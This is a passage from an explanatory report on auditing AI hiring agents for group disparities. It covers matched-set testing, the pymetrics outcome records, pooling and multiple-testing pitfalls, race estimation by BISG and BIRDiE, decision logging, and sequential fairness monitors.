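In a second stage, 500 US adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, each time picking the one that more urgently needed a review. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. If an employer asks a few colleagues which disparities look worrying, the answers may therefore depend mostly on which colleagues it asks.

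### What a test of the whole agent needs

The matched-set method still works for a complete agent, but the tester has to control more of the agent's environment. The test needs the final instructions, the real limit on how many applicants may advance, and advertisements from the range of jobs the agent will handle. Spreading the employer's 2,000 matched sets over 20 advertisements would give a good estimate of the average gap, but each advertisement would get only 100 sets. At a 10% flip rate, that is enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. The employer could retest the advertisements with the largest gaps on new cases to find out which gaps are real.

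The agent's tools also have to work during the test. Invented applicants have no history on the web, so a live search would find either nothing or a stranger with the same name. The tester can build a closed set of web pages for each applicant, identical across all copies of that applicant except for the group signal. It helps to run the test twice, once with the agent's own searches and once with the same search results supplied for every copy. If a gap between groups appears only in the first run, the agent's searches are the likely cause.

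To test an agent with memory, the tester should load a realistic history, save that state and restore it before each run. Otherwise, the agent might remember the first copy of an application when it assesses the second. A separate test can feed the agent several weeks of past applications in order and repeat the matched sets at intervals, to see whether the gap grows as memories accumulate.

Testers should log the agent's searches, retrieved documents, tool settings and intermediate scores. When the final decisions differ between groups, they can look for the earliest step at which the copies diverge by more than noise. The noise floor must be measured on complete runs, because an agent that takes ten steps has more chances to vary than a model that answers once. If the decision flips in 20% of matched sets instead of 10%, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,920 sets instead of 1,960.

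The employer needs to repeat the test after any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory. A change of hosting service may also affect the results. Young and Matthews found that changing both name and gender altered 11.7% of Gemini's triage decisions, while changing only the name, to another of the same gender and race, altered 18.5%. They ran the two tests through different cloud services, which may explain why the smaller change altered more decisions.

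The repeat test can be smaller if the employer accepts a less precise answer. About 870 matched sets are enough to detect a 3-point gap in the new version at a 10% flip rate. Detecting a 3-point change in the gap since the old version takes about twice as many sets for each version, because both estimates contain error. The employer can run either test only if it knows the model has changed, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model.

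## What do the outcome records of deployed systems reveal, and what do they hide?

Even a thorough test covers only the cases the tester chose, so an employer has to look at the record of an agent's decisions to learn what happens to real applicants. Vendors seldom show such records to outsiders, but pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, gave independent researchers four years of them. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. When they examined positions separately, about one in ten of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

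### The pymetrics records

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. The average position received 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rarely considered anyone the model had not recommended.

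pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model it built, and its own researchers had earlier reported pooled results with no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. The table sets the pooled rates beside the results for separate positions. Here a position has adverse impact if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the z-test is significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
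|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |

The 82 positions in the last row received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of all Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models for the affected positions had recommended every group at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

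The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions partly because the z-test has more data for a position with many Black applicants, so it is more likely to detect a gap there than an equal gap in one with few. The 10.62% includes only detected cases, so the true share could be higher.

### How pooling hides a gap

Two jobs are enough to show how a pooled ratio can look perfect while both jobs fail the four-fifths rule:

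| | A advanced | B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Pooled | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.0 |

Group B is at a disadvantage in job 1 and group A in job 2. With 100 applicants per group, z is about 4.4 in each job, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The average would look fair, but Black applicants for the finance jobs would gain nothing from the warehouse recommendations.

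In the pymetrics data, grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose the hiring agent in the running example advances 60% of applicants for one kind of job and 30% for the other, regardless of group. If two-thirds of group A but only about 27% of group B apply for the job with the higher rate, the agent advances 50% of A and 38% of B overall. The pooled ratio is 0.76, although each job's ratio is 1.0. The employer might still want to ask why so few members of B apply for the job with the higher rate, but changing how the agent judges applications would not be the right response.

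Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position, as the 1978 federal guidelines did. They point out that New York's official guidance on Local Law 144 appears to combine data from different positions and employers in its sample calculation. A vendor that pools similar jobs to help small employers should first check that the gaps disadvantage the same group in each job.

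### The opposite danger of slicing too finely

An employer that divides its records into many small groups will miss real gaps and find false ones. Suppose the hiring agent's 10,000 daily applications cover 100 jobs, with 50 applicants from each group for each job. If the true rates are 50% and 38% for every job, a z-test on one day's records has only about a 22% chance of detecting the gap in any given job. An 80% chance would require about 270 applicants per group for each job. If the agent gives every applicant a 44% chance of advancing, B's ratio will still fall below 0.8 in roughly one job in six by chance.

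Requiring statistical significance removes many of these false alarms, but not all of them. Among 772 tests at the 5% level, about 39 would be significant even if no real difference existed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the problem by making the standard depend on how many tests the analyst runs. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05:

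| Job | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | flagged |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | flagged |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | flagged |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | not flagged |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | not flagged |

The procedure finds the lowest row in which the p-value is within its limit, here job 3, and flags that job and every job above it. Job 4 is not flagged, although it would have counted as significant in a single test. The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs to 5% or less, given certain conditions on how the tests are related. A stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, would require each job's p-value to be below 0.01 and would flag only the first job.

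In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Bommasani and colleagues treat the corrected figures as their main results but think the uncorrected ones may matter equally for enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer. The number of jobs tested matters to an employer deciding which of its hundred jobs to examine first, because false alarms waste its time, but it is irrelevant to an applicant rejected for a single job.

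The Mantel–Haenszel test compares the groups within each job and then adds up the differences, so it can reveal a gap that is hard to detect in any one small job. In the example with 100 jobs, the expected z is about 1.2 within one job and about 12 for all the jobs combined. The test also avoids the false gap that arises when groups apply for different jobs. But it can't detect opposite gaps that cancel out, as in jobs 1 and 2 above, so the employer also needs to check each job separately.

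### Rejection by every employer

A vendor's records can also show what happens to one person across many employers. Among pymetrics applicants, 10% of those who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

Some applicants would be rejected everywhere even if every decision were independent, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often this would happen. For example, if three positions reject 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants, someone who applies to all three would have a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) of being rejected by all of them. The observed rate of total rejection exceeded this baseline for every number of applications they examined.

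Two known mechanisms would produce such a pattern. First, pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so one bad session could affect many applications. Second, 42 of its models served more than one employer, so an applicant could receive the same score twice while believing that two companies had assessed them separately.

The researchers also found that the independence baseline closely matched the results of Kline's study, in which 108 large US companies received fictitious applications. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Suppose four employers share no software and make their errors independently. Each rejects 20% of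 strong applicants and 80% of weak ones, and half of all applicants are strong. Every employer then rejects 50% overall, so the baseline predicts that all four will reject about 6% of applicants, but they actually reject about 21%. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, and without one nobody can tell how much of the excess came from the shared vendor.

In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. When the researchers drew jobs only from those that people with similar application histories had tried, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the baseline.

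Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm increases exclusion. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. With two jobs and three candidates, one candidate misses out whether the employers use the same ranking or different ones. They accept that different people may miss out, but they find no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to exclude a whole racial group more often. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

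Their argument is sound for the total number of jobs, but it does not settle whether it is fair for one set of game results to affect a person's applications for 330 days. It also depends on someone examining the shared algorithm. Each pymetrics client saw only its own rejection of an applicant, and only the vendor could link the rejections from different clients.

### Limits on what the records establish

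The pymetrics models were conventional classifiers that scored game play. They did not read résumés, search the web or see names, and they always gave the same data the same score. We therefore can't assume that a language-model agent would also have adverse impact in 10.62% of jobs. But the arithmetic of pooling and slicing records is the same for any system.

The study did not measure whether the scores predicted job performance, so an employer might have been able to justify some of the gaps, and the researchers could not determine whether a fairer model would have worked equally well. They saw the recommendations but not the final hiring decisions. The US legal standard they applied may not cover many of the positions, because pymetrics screened applicants worldwide. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was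 London.

### When applicants' groups are unknown

About 60% of the pymetrics applicants have no recorded race. Some chose not to give it, and others were never asked, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported a race, so more than half of the 1,746 positions could not contribute to the result for Black applicants. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result.

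Self-reported data are usually the best available, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a hiring agent advances 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose also that 40% of B report their group to the employer and 45% of them advance, compared with about 33% of the rest. If the members of A who answer are typical of A, the employer would calculate a ratio of 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90, and wrongly conclude that the agent passes. Employers can reduce this risk by explaining why they ask, keeping the answers away from the agent and the recruiters, and reporting how many people declined.

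US law creates much of the gap in demographic data on lending. Lenders must collect race and ethnicity for most home loans but generally may not ask for them on other credit applications. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes how rules meant to ensure fairness restrict the data needed to check it. EU law also restricts such data, though the AI Act makes an exception for bias checks. Xin and colleagues favour an approach that the UK government has explored, in which a trusted third party holds the sensitive data and compares outcomes across groups without revealing anyone's group to the company.

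### Estimating race from a name and address

When people haven't been asked their race, US analysts commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used BISG to detect disparities in car loans, and the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million. The US government's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements also specifies a version of BISG, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025).

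The formula is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g a place. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in that place. The sum in the denominator covers all the groups, so the probabilities add up to 1. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) works through the case of a person named Smith who lives in California:

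| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability for this Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 0.0580 | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 0.0134 | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.0043 | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.0029 | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.0013 | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.0007 | 0.83% |

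The address lowers the probability that this Smith is Black from 22% to 17%, because Black Americans are less likely than Americans overall to live in California. The CFPB used areas much smaller than a state, often a few streets. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live, which is false where relatives live near each other.

The CFPB checked the method on 190,435 mortgage applications with known race. In randomly chosen pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the method gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. For American Indian and multiracial applicants, the estimated probabilities had almost no correlation with their reported group. The CFPB left out about 12% of the applicants in the original sample, almost all of whom had surnames that were not on the Census Bureau's list.

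### How estimated groups distort a gap

A method can sort people well and still measure a disparity badly. Suppose the hiring agent's employer knows no one's group, and that applicants from one town have one of two surnames, in equal numbers. Of the people with the first surname, 80% belong to group B, compared with 10% of those with the second. The agent advances 50% of A and 38% of B regardless of surname. The employer therefore sees that 40.4% of people with the first surname advance and 48.8% of those with the second. It could estimate the gap in three ways:

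| Method | Estimated rate for A | Estimated rate for B | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign everyone to their likelier group | 48.8% | 40.4% | 8.4 | 0.83 |
| Count everyone partly in both groups | 47.3% | 41.3% | 5.9 | 0.87 |
| Solve for the two groups' rates | 50.0% | 38.0% | 12.0 | 0.76 |

Assigning people to their likelier group puts some members of A into B and the reverse, so the two rates move towards each other. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, give the size of the error when surnames do not affect the outcome among people of the same race and place:

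measured gap = true gap × (1 − e_A − e_B)

In this formula, e_A is the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and e_B is the share of people labelled B who really belong to A. In the example, 12 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.2) is 8.4. This labelling error alone would make the agent appear to pass the four-fifths rule.

Using a cut-off also gives inaccurate group sizes. When the CFPB counted only people with at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic, it undercounted Hispanic applicants by 25%. Adding up the probabilities overcounted them by only 4%. This favors using probabilities to count people, but the table shows that using them as weights can make the error in the gap worse.

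The last method in the table uses the difference between surnames to recover the groups' rates. If a and b are the rates for A and B in percent, the employer can solve two equations:

0.2a + 0.8b = 40.4
0.9a + 0.1b = 48.8

The only solution is a = 50 and b = 38. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) developed a method called BIRDiE that extends this idea to thousands of surnames and many places at once. They tested it on North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. The most widely used BISG estimate was 24.1 points, while BIRDiE's was 48.5.

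BIRDiE works only if surnames make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. An agent that reads names could break this condition by reacting to them. Weighting by probabilities instead assumes that race makes no further difference once the analyst has accounted for name, place and the other characteristics. McCartan and colleagues think this may be reasonable for an algorithm if the probabilities take account of everything the algorithm used. It is unrealistic to expect that for an agent that reads résumés and has web access. BIRDiE is easier to justify if the employer removes surnames before the agent sees an application. An employer that leaves them in can use a matched-set test to check whether they affect decisions.

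Estimated race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues linked the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters to typical car insurance prices for their postcode, age and gender. By self-reported race, prices were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Mislabelling alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by estimated race was $3.42. The method tends to assign people to the main racial group in their neighbourhood, and prices also depend on the neighbourhood, so its errors were related to price. A hiring agent that favours short commutes could cause the same problem. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes estimating race from surnames alone to address errors linked to location, though this gives a less precise answer.

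Standard BISG also needs a table of surnames by race, which few countries publish. Chasalow and colleagues replace the table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can generate. The lists alone can mislead. "Lee" is on the Asian list, but most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black. The method corrects for this by comparing where similar names are common with where each group lives. It performed about as well as BISG on US voter files, and also worked on the 1900 US census and the Lebanese voter registry.

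None of these methods can reliably identify one person's race, and an employer should not store its best guess as a fact about an applicant. The title of *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) makes the same distinction between labelling individuals and measuring groups. If some applicants have reported their group, the employer can estimate the gap among them twice, once using the reported groups and once using the inferred ones. A large difference between the two estimates is a reason not to trust the estimate for everyone else.

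### What a decision log must record

The pymetrics study was possible because each row of the company's data held the application date, the position, the employer, an anonymous applicant number, a model number, the score and, for some people, their reported race and gender. Without the position, the researchers could have calculated only the pooled ratios. They did not have applicants' names, so they could not have estimated race where it was missing.

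An AI agent needs a fuller log because it takes more steps and is harder to rerun. pymetrics could run an old application through another model years later, but an agent might give a different answer when rerun, or the supplier might have withdrawn its underlying model.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Job, employer and location | Comparing groups within each job |
| An applicant number that stays the same across applications | Finding repeated rejections and removing duplicates |
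| Time of the decision, and versions of the model, instructions and tools | Linking a change in the gap to a change in the agent |
| The application as the agent received it, with any documents it retrieved | Looking for the cause of a gap and building new matched sets |
| The result of each step, the final score, and the cut-off or number of places | Finding the step at which the groups diverge |
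| Errors, time-outs and requests for more information | Detecting a group whose applications more often go undecided |
| Any human change to the decision, and the final outcome | Separating the agent's effect from the recruiter's |
| Group membership and its source: reported, estimated or missing | Calculating the gap and judging how far to trust it |

The employer should keep the group data in a separate file with tighter access, linked to the log by applicant number, so that neither the agent nor a recruiter sees it. If the employer plans to estimate race, it must do so before deleting names and addresses, and it should store the probability for every group, not just the most likely one.

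It also has to keep the log long enough to detect a gap and investigate it. If a job attracts two applicants a day from each group, it takes about four and a half months to reach the 270 applicants per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the hiring agent's. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs leaves little time after that to investigate, while California's four-year requirement would leave ample time.

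A log of decisions can't show whether the agent rejected people who would have done the job well. The employer can later add performance ratings for the people it hires, but it will have none for those it turns away. One solution is to advance a small random sample of the applicants the agent would have rejected and mark them in the log. In the running example, a 1% sample would be 56 people a day.

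## How can a monitor detect a growing disparity without constant false alarms?

An employer with a good log could run the z-test on the hiring agent's decisions every morning. The test would detect the 12-point gap on the first day, but it would also raise repeated false alarms if the agent treated both groups equally. Sequential tests solve this problem and can still detect a gap this large after about an hour of applications. Detection is slower when the gap or the group is small, and much slower when the employer has to wait to learn who was qualified.

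### Why a daily 5% test produces false alarms

When two groups have equal selection rates, a 5% test still reports a significant gap one time in 20. If each morning's test covers only the previous day's decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95^n, and the employer should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Testing all the decisions since launch produces fewer, because each test mostly reuses the data from the day before, but the chance still grows:

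| Daily tests so far | At least one false alarm, testing each day's data separately | At least one false alarm, testing all data since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

A simple correction is to halve the allowance every day, to 2.5% on the first day, 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But by the tenth day z would have to pass 4.1 instead of 1.96, and a moderate gap that opens late could go undetected.

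Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, compared both approaches with a sequential test on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an uncorrected test found real gaps sooner than the sequential test in only a few cases, and in those its false-alarm rate was above 50%. The halving method was usually slower.

### Testing by betting

The sequential test that Chugg and colleagues use keeps an imaginary sum of money and bets it on the agent's next decisions. If the agent treats the groups equally, no betting strategy can make money on average. A large profit is therefore evidence of a disparity. To check whether the hiring agent favours group A, the monitor works as follows:

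1. It starts with one unit of wealth.
2. Before seeing the next decisions, it stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on group A.
3. It takes the next applicant from each group, ideally for the same job, so that differences between jobs do not affect the bet. If only the A applicant advances, it wins the stake. If only the B applicant advances, it loses the stake. If both or neither advance, its wealth stays the same.
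4. It repeats this with each new pair and raises the alarm if its wealth reaches 20.

In symbols, with a and b equal to 1 for an applicant who advances and 0 for one who doesn't:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(a − b)]

With a stake of 0.24, if only A advances in a pair, the wealth rises from 1 to 1.24. If only B advances in the next pair, the wealth falls to 1.24 × 0.76, or about 0.94.

The alarm level of 20 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, since 1 / 0.05 = 20. Suppose 1,000 employers monitor agents that treat both groups equally. Each starts with 1 unit and stops betting if its wealth reaches 20. Because the bets are fair, their total wealth stays at 1,000 units on average, so on average at most 50 of them (5%) can ever reach 20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches the alarm level. An employer can therefore check after every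 pair, indefinitely, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

### How quickly the alarm comes

At the hiring agent's rates of 50% and 38%, only the A applicant advances in 0.50 × 0.62 = 31% of pairs, and only the B applicant in 0.50 × 0.38 = 19%. The best fixed stake is the difference between these divided by their sum, 0.12 / 0.50 = 0.24. Because wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up from pair to pair, and the average growth per pair is

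0.31 × ln(1.24) + 0.19 × ln(0.76) ≈ 0.01454

The alarm needs growth of ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes roughly 206 pairs. That is 412 applications, about an hour of traffic if they arrive evenly through the day. Individual runs vary a lot. Roughly half would reach 20 within about 165 pairs, and about one in ten would need more than 400.

A stake can be too high. At 0.5, the average growth is slightly negative, so the monitor would tend to lose money even though the agent favours A. An employer that doesn't know the gap in advance can't calculate the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues have the monitor learn it. The stake starts at zero. After each pair, a formula called Online Newton Step moves it towards the group that has been winning, within limits of −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake is a bet on B, so the same test can also detect a disparity against A. The figure of 206 pairs assumes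 a well-chosen stake, and a real monitor will usually need more because it takes time to learn one.

Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs, even with the best stake for each gap:

| Selection rates, A and B | Best stake | Pairs until the alarm | Time at 10,000 applications a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 38% | 0.24 | 206 | 1 hour |
| 50% and 44% | 0.12 | 830 | 4 hours |
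| 50% and 47% | 0.06 | 3,330 | 16 hours |
| 50% and 48% | 0.04 | 7,490 | 36 hours |

Small groups also slow the monitor because each pair needs one applicant from each group. If only 200 of the daily applicants belonged to group B, collecting 206 pairs would take about a day. The employer could shorten this by comparing each B applicant with the average result for all A applicants since the previous B applicant, a method that Chugg and colleagues also cover. Averaging removes most of the noise from group A and roughly halves the number of B applicants needed. A job with two applicants a day from each group has no extra A applicants to average, so collecting 206 pairs would take more than three months.

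Making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 1,000 cuts the lifetime false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, and the expected wait rises from 206 pairs to 475. An employer that runs a separate monitor for each of 100 jobs could expect up to five false alarms with every level at 20. Raising the level to 2,000 limits the chance of any false alarm across all the jobs to 5%. At 50 applicants per group per day, the expected wait for each job would rise from about four days to ten and a half.

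### When the disparity begins after a fair period

The 206-pair figure assumes that the gap exists from the start. In the earlier model-update example, the gap opens only after 30 days of equal 50% rates. A monitor with a fixed stake of 0.24 would lose almost all of its wealth during those 30 days and would need about another 30 days for its wealth to recover and reach 20.

A learned stake stays close to zero while the groups have equal rates, so the monitor loses much less. But the learning steps shrink as data accumulate, so the monitor is slow to raise its stake after a long fair period. Chugg and colleagues prove that it will still raise the alarm eventually if the gap persists. Their bound on the expected time does not guarantee a quick response, because it holds only up to a constant factor that also applies to the length of the fair period.

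A monitor can avoid this problem by resetting its wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The employer then gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise one. Instead, the employer chooses an alarm level, c, which keeps false alarms at least c pairs apart on average. A level of 1.8 million, the number of pairs in a year, would allow no more than about one false alarm a year. With a stake of 0.24, the monitor would then detect the example's gap in about 990 pairs, or just under five hours, whenever the gap began. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points to a general family of such methods, called e-detectors.

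The older version of this idea is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their total passes a threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies it to the gap between selection rates. At each observation, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 11 points (an allowed gap of 10 plus 1 of slack), and it raises an alert when the total passes 10 points. With one observation a day, a steady 12-point gap would trigger an alert on day 11 and a 20-point gap on day 2. The false-alarm rate depends on how noisy the daily figures are as well as on these settings. The paper simulated drift and did not observe any in a live system.

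*KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to differences in error rates between groups of patients. It reports the average time to a false alarm and the detection delay, both of which an employer needs to compare monitors. The paper describes the work as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

### How large a gap should trigger the alarm

Because a test of exact equality will eventually raise an alarm about even a trivial gap, Chugg and colleagues let the employer set a tolerance, ε, and bet only that the gap is larger:

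new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(a − b − ε)]

A second bet covers the opposite direction. The monitor raises the alarm when either bet reaches 40, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%. With a 5-point tolerance and the best stake, the hiring agent's 12-point gap would trigger the alarm after about 740 pairs, or three and a half hours. With a 10-point tolerance it would take about 9,000 pairs, or nearly two days, because the gap exceeds the tolerance by only 2 points.

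An employer can test the four-fifths rule the same way by replacing a − b with 0.8a − b. If B's true rate is at least 80% of A's, this bet can't make money on average. The hiring agent's impact ratio of 0.76 is close to the 0.8 limit, so the alarm would take about 6,000 pairs to go off, or a little over a day.

An audit may end without an answer when the gap is close to the limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares how well two explanations fit the data, one with a gap within the limit and one with a gap above it. The audit stops when one explanation fits much better or the auditor runs out of queries. In the paper's experiments, audits of systems near the limit were often inconclusive. For example, if the limit were 10 percentage points and 500 decisions from each group showed hiring rates of 50% and 38%, the best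 explanation with a gap above the limit would make the data only about 1.2 times as likely as the best one with a gap within it.

The employer should choose the tolerance before launch, when nobody has a reason to raise it to silence an alarm. The choice depends on the harm as well as the statistics. An employer might reasonably want to know about a 2-point gap, which amounts to 100 interviews a day, even though the ratio would be 0.96.

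### Monitors that estimate the gap

A betting test can detect a gap but does not estimate its size. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update an estimate of the gap and its error bound after every decision. Each update takes less than a millisecond. The simplest kind of monitor assumes that each group's selection rate is constant. It keeps a running average for each group and subtracts one from the other to estimate the gap.

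The error bound can make either of two promises. A pointwise bound is correct with, say, 95% probability at any one time that the employer chooses in advance. A uniform bound has a 95% chance of being correct at every time, including all future ones. Cano and colleagues point out that a pointwise monitor will almost surely be wrong at some point in an endless run, which is the same problem as repeating a 5% test. They give these bounds for a rate estimated from t decisions, where δ is the permitted chance of error:

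pointwise error = √[ ln(2/δ) / (2t) ]
uniform error = √[ 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(t) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t ]

After one day of 5,000 applications per group, with the 5% error split between the groups, the pointwise monitor would report a gap of 12 points, plus or minus 4.2, and the uniform monitor would report the same gap, plus or minus 9.0. The uniform interval would first exclude zero after about 13 hours, much later than the betting test's alarm. An employer could use the betting test to raise the alarm and the uniform interval to judge the size of the gap.

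Real decisions may depend on earlier events, so *Monitoring of Static Fairness* also covers Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. If the monitor can't observe the full state, its method must assume that the process has already settled into its long-run pattern. It also needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process. Cano and colleagues show why with a process that has a 90% rate in one state and a 10% rate in the other, and usually stays in the same state for a long time. A monitor that observes only one of these states would report the wrong long-run average with high confidence. With the correction for a mixing time of 100 events, the pointwise error for a simple rate is 30 times as wide, so the same precision requires 900 times as many decisions.

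### When the quantity being monitored changes

Some decisions change the people they affect. In lending, for example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. A policy that looks fair for each loan can therefore widen the gap between groups' average scores over time.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for this case. It requires a change function that gives each event's effect on the group's average, but it doesn't require the bank's policy or predictions of who will repay. For example, if a repayment raises one borrower's score by 1 in a group of 100, the group's average rises by 0.01.

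The monitor subtracts all the earlier changes from each new score, averages the results to estimate where the group started, and adds the changes back. Suppose the scores are 6, 4 and 5, and the first two borrowers repay. The adjusted scores are 6, 3.99 and 4.98, which average 4.99. Adding back the total change of 0.02 gives a current estimate of 5.01. The monitor does this for both groups and reports the difference with a pointwise error bound.

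In simulated lending, the monitor tracked the true gap and updated in about three microseconds. A policy that only maximised the bank's reward became fairer in the long run than one designed to give eligible people in both groups the same chance of a loan. The monitor could detect this without knowing which policy was in use. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the bank learns immediately whether each loan is repaid, but a real bank waits months or years. A change function for hiring would also be hard to write, because nobody knows how much one rejection changes the next day's applicants.

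### Monitors that check single decisions

Monitoring selection rates can't show whether the agent treated a particular applicant unfairly. *Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, describes a monitor that checks each case by sending the system altered copies of the input, looking for a similar but invented person who gets a very different result. The user must define how to measure similarity and how much results may differ at a given level of similarity.

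The monitor then returns a fairness score:

fairness score = (allowed difference − actual difference) / allowed difference

If the limit for two similar applicants is 5 points and their scores differ by 12, the result is (5 − 12) / 5, or −1.4. Any negative result means the difference exceeds the chosen limit. The monitor also shows the invented applicant to the person overseeing the system. Baum and colleagues imagine a PhD applicant whose low score would lead to rejection. Her invented counterpart differs only in having attended the next university down in an official ranking, but scores much higher. The overseer finds that most students at the real applicant's university are people of colour, which reveals possible racial discrimination.

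If the search finds no such counterpart before it runs out of time, one may still exist. Baum and colleagues warn that a tool should not give the impression that it has proved a decision fair.

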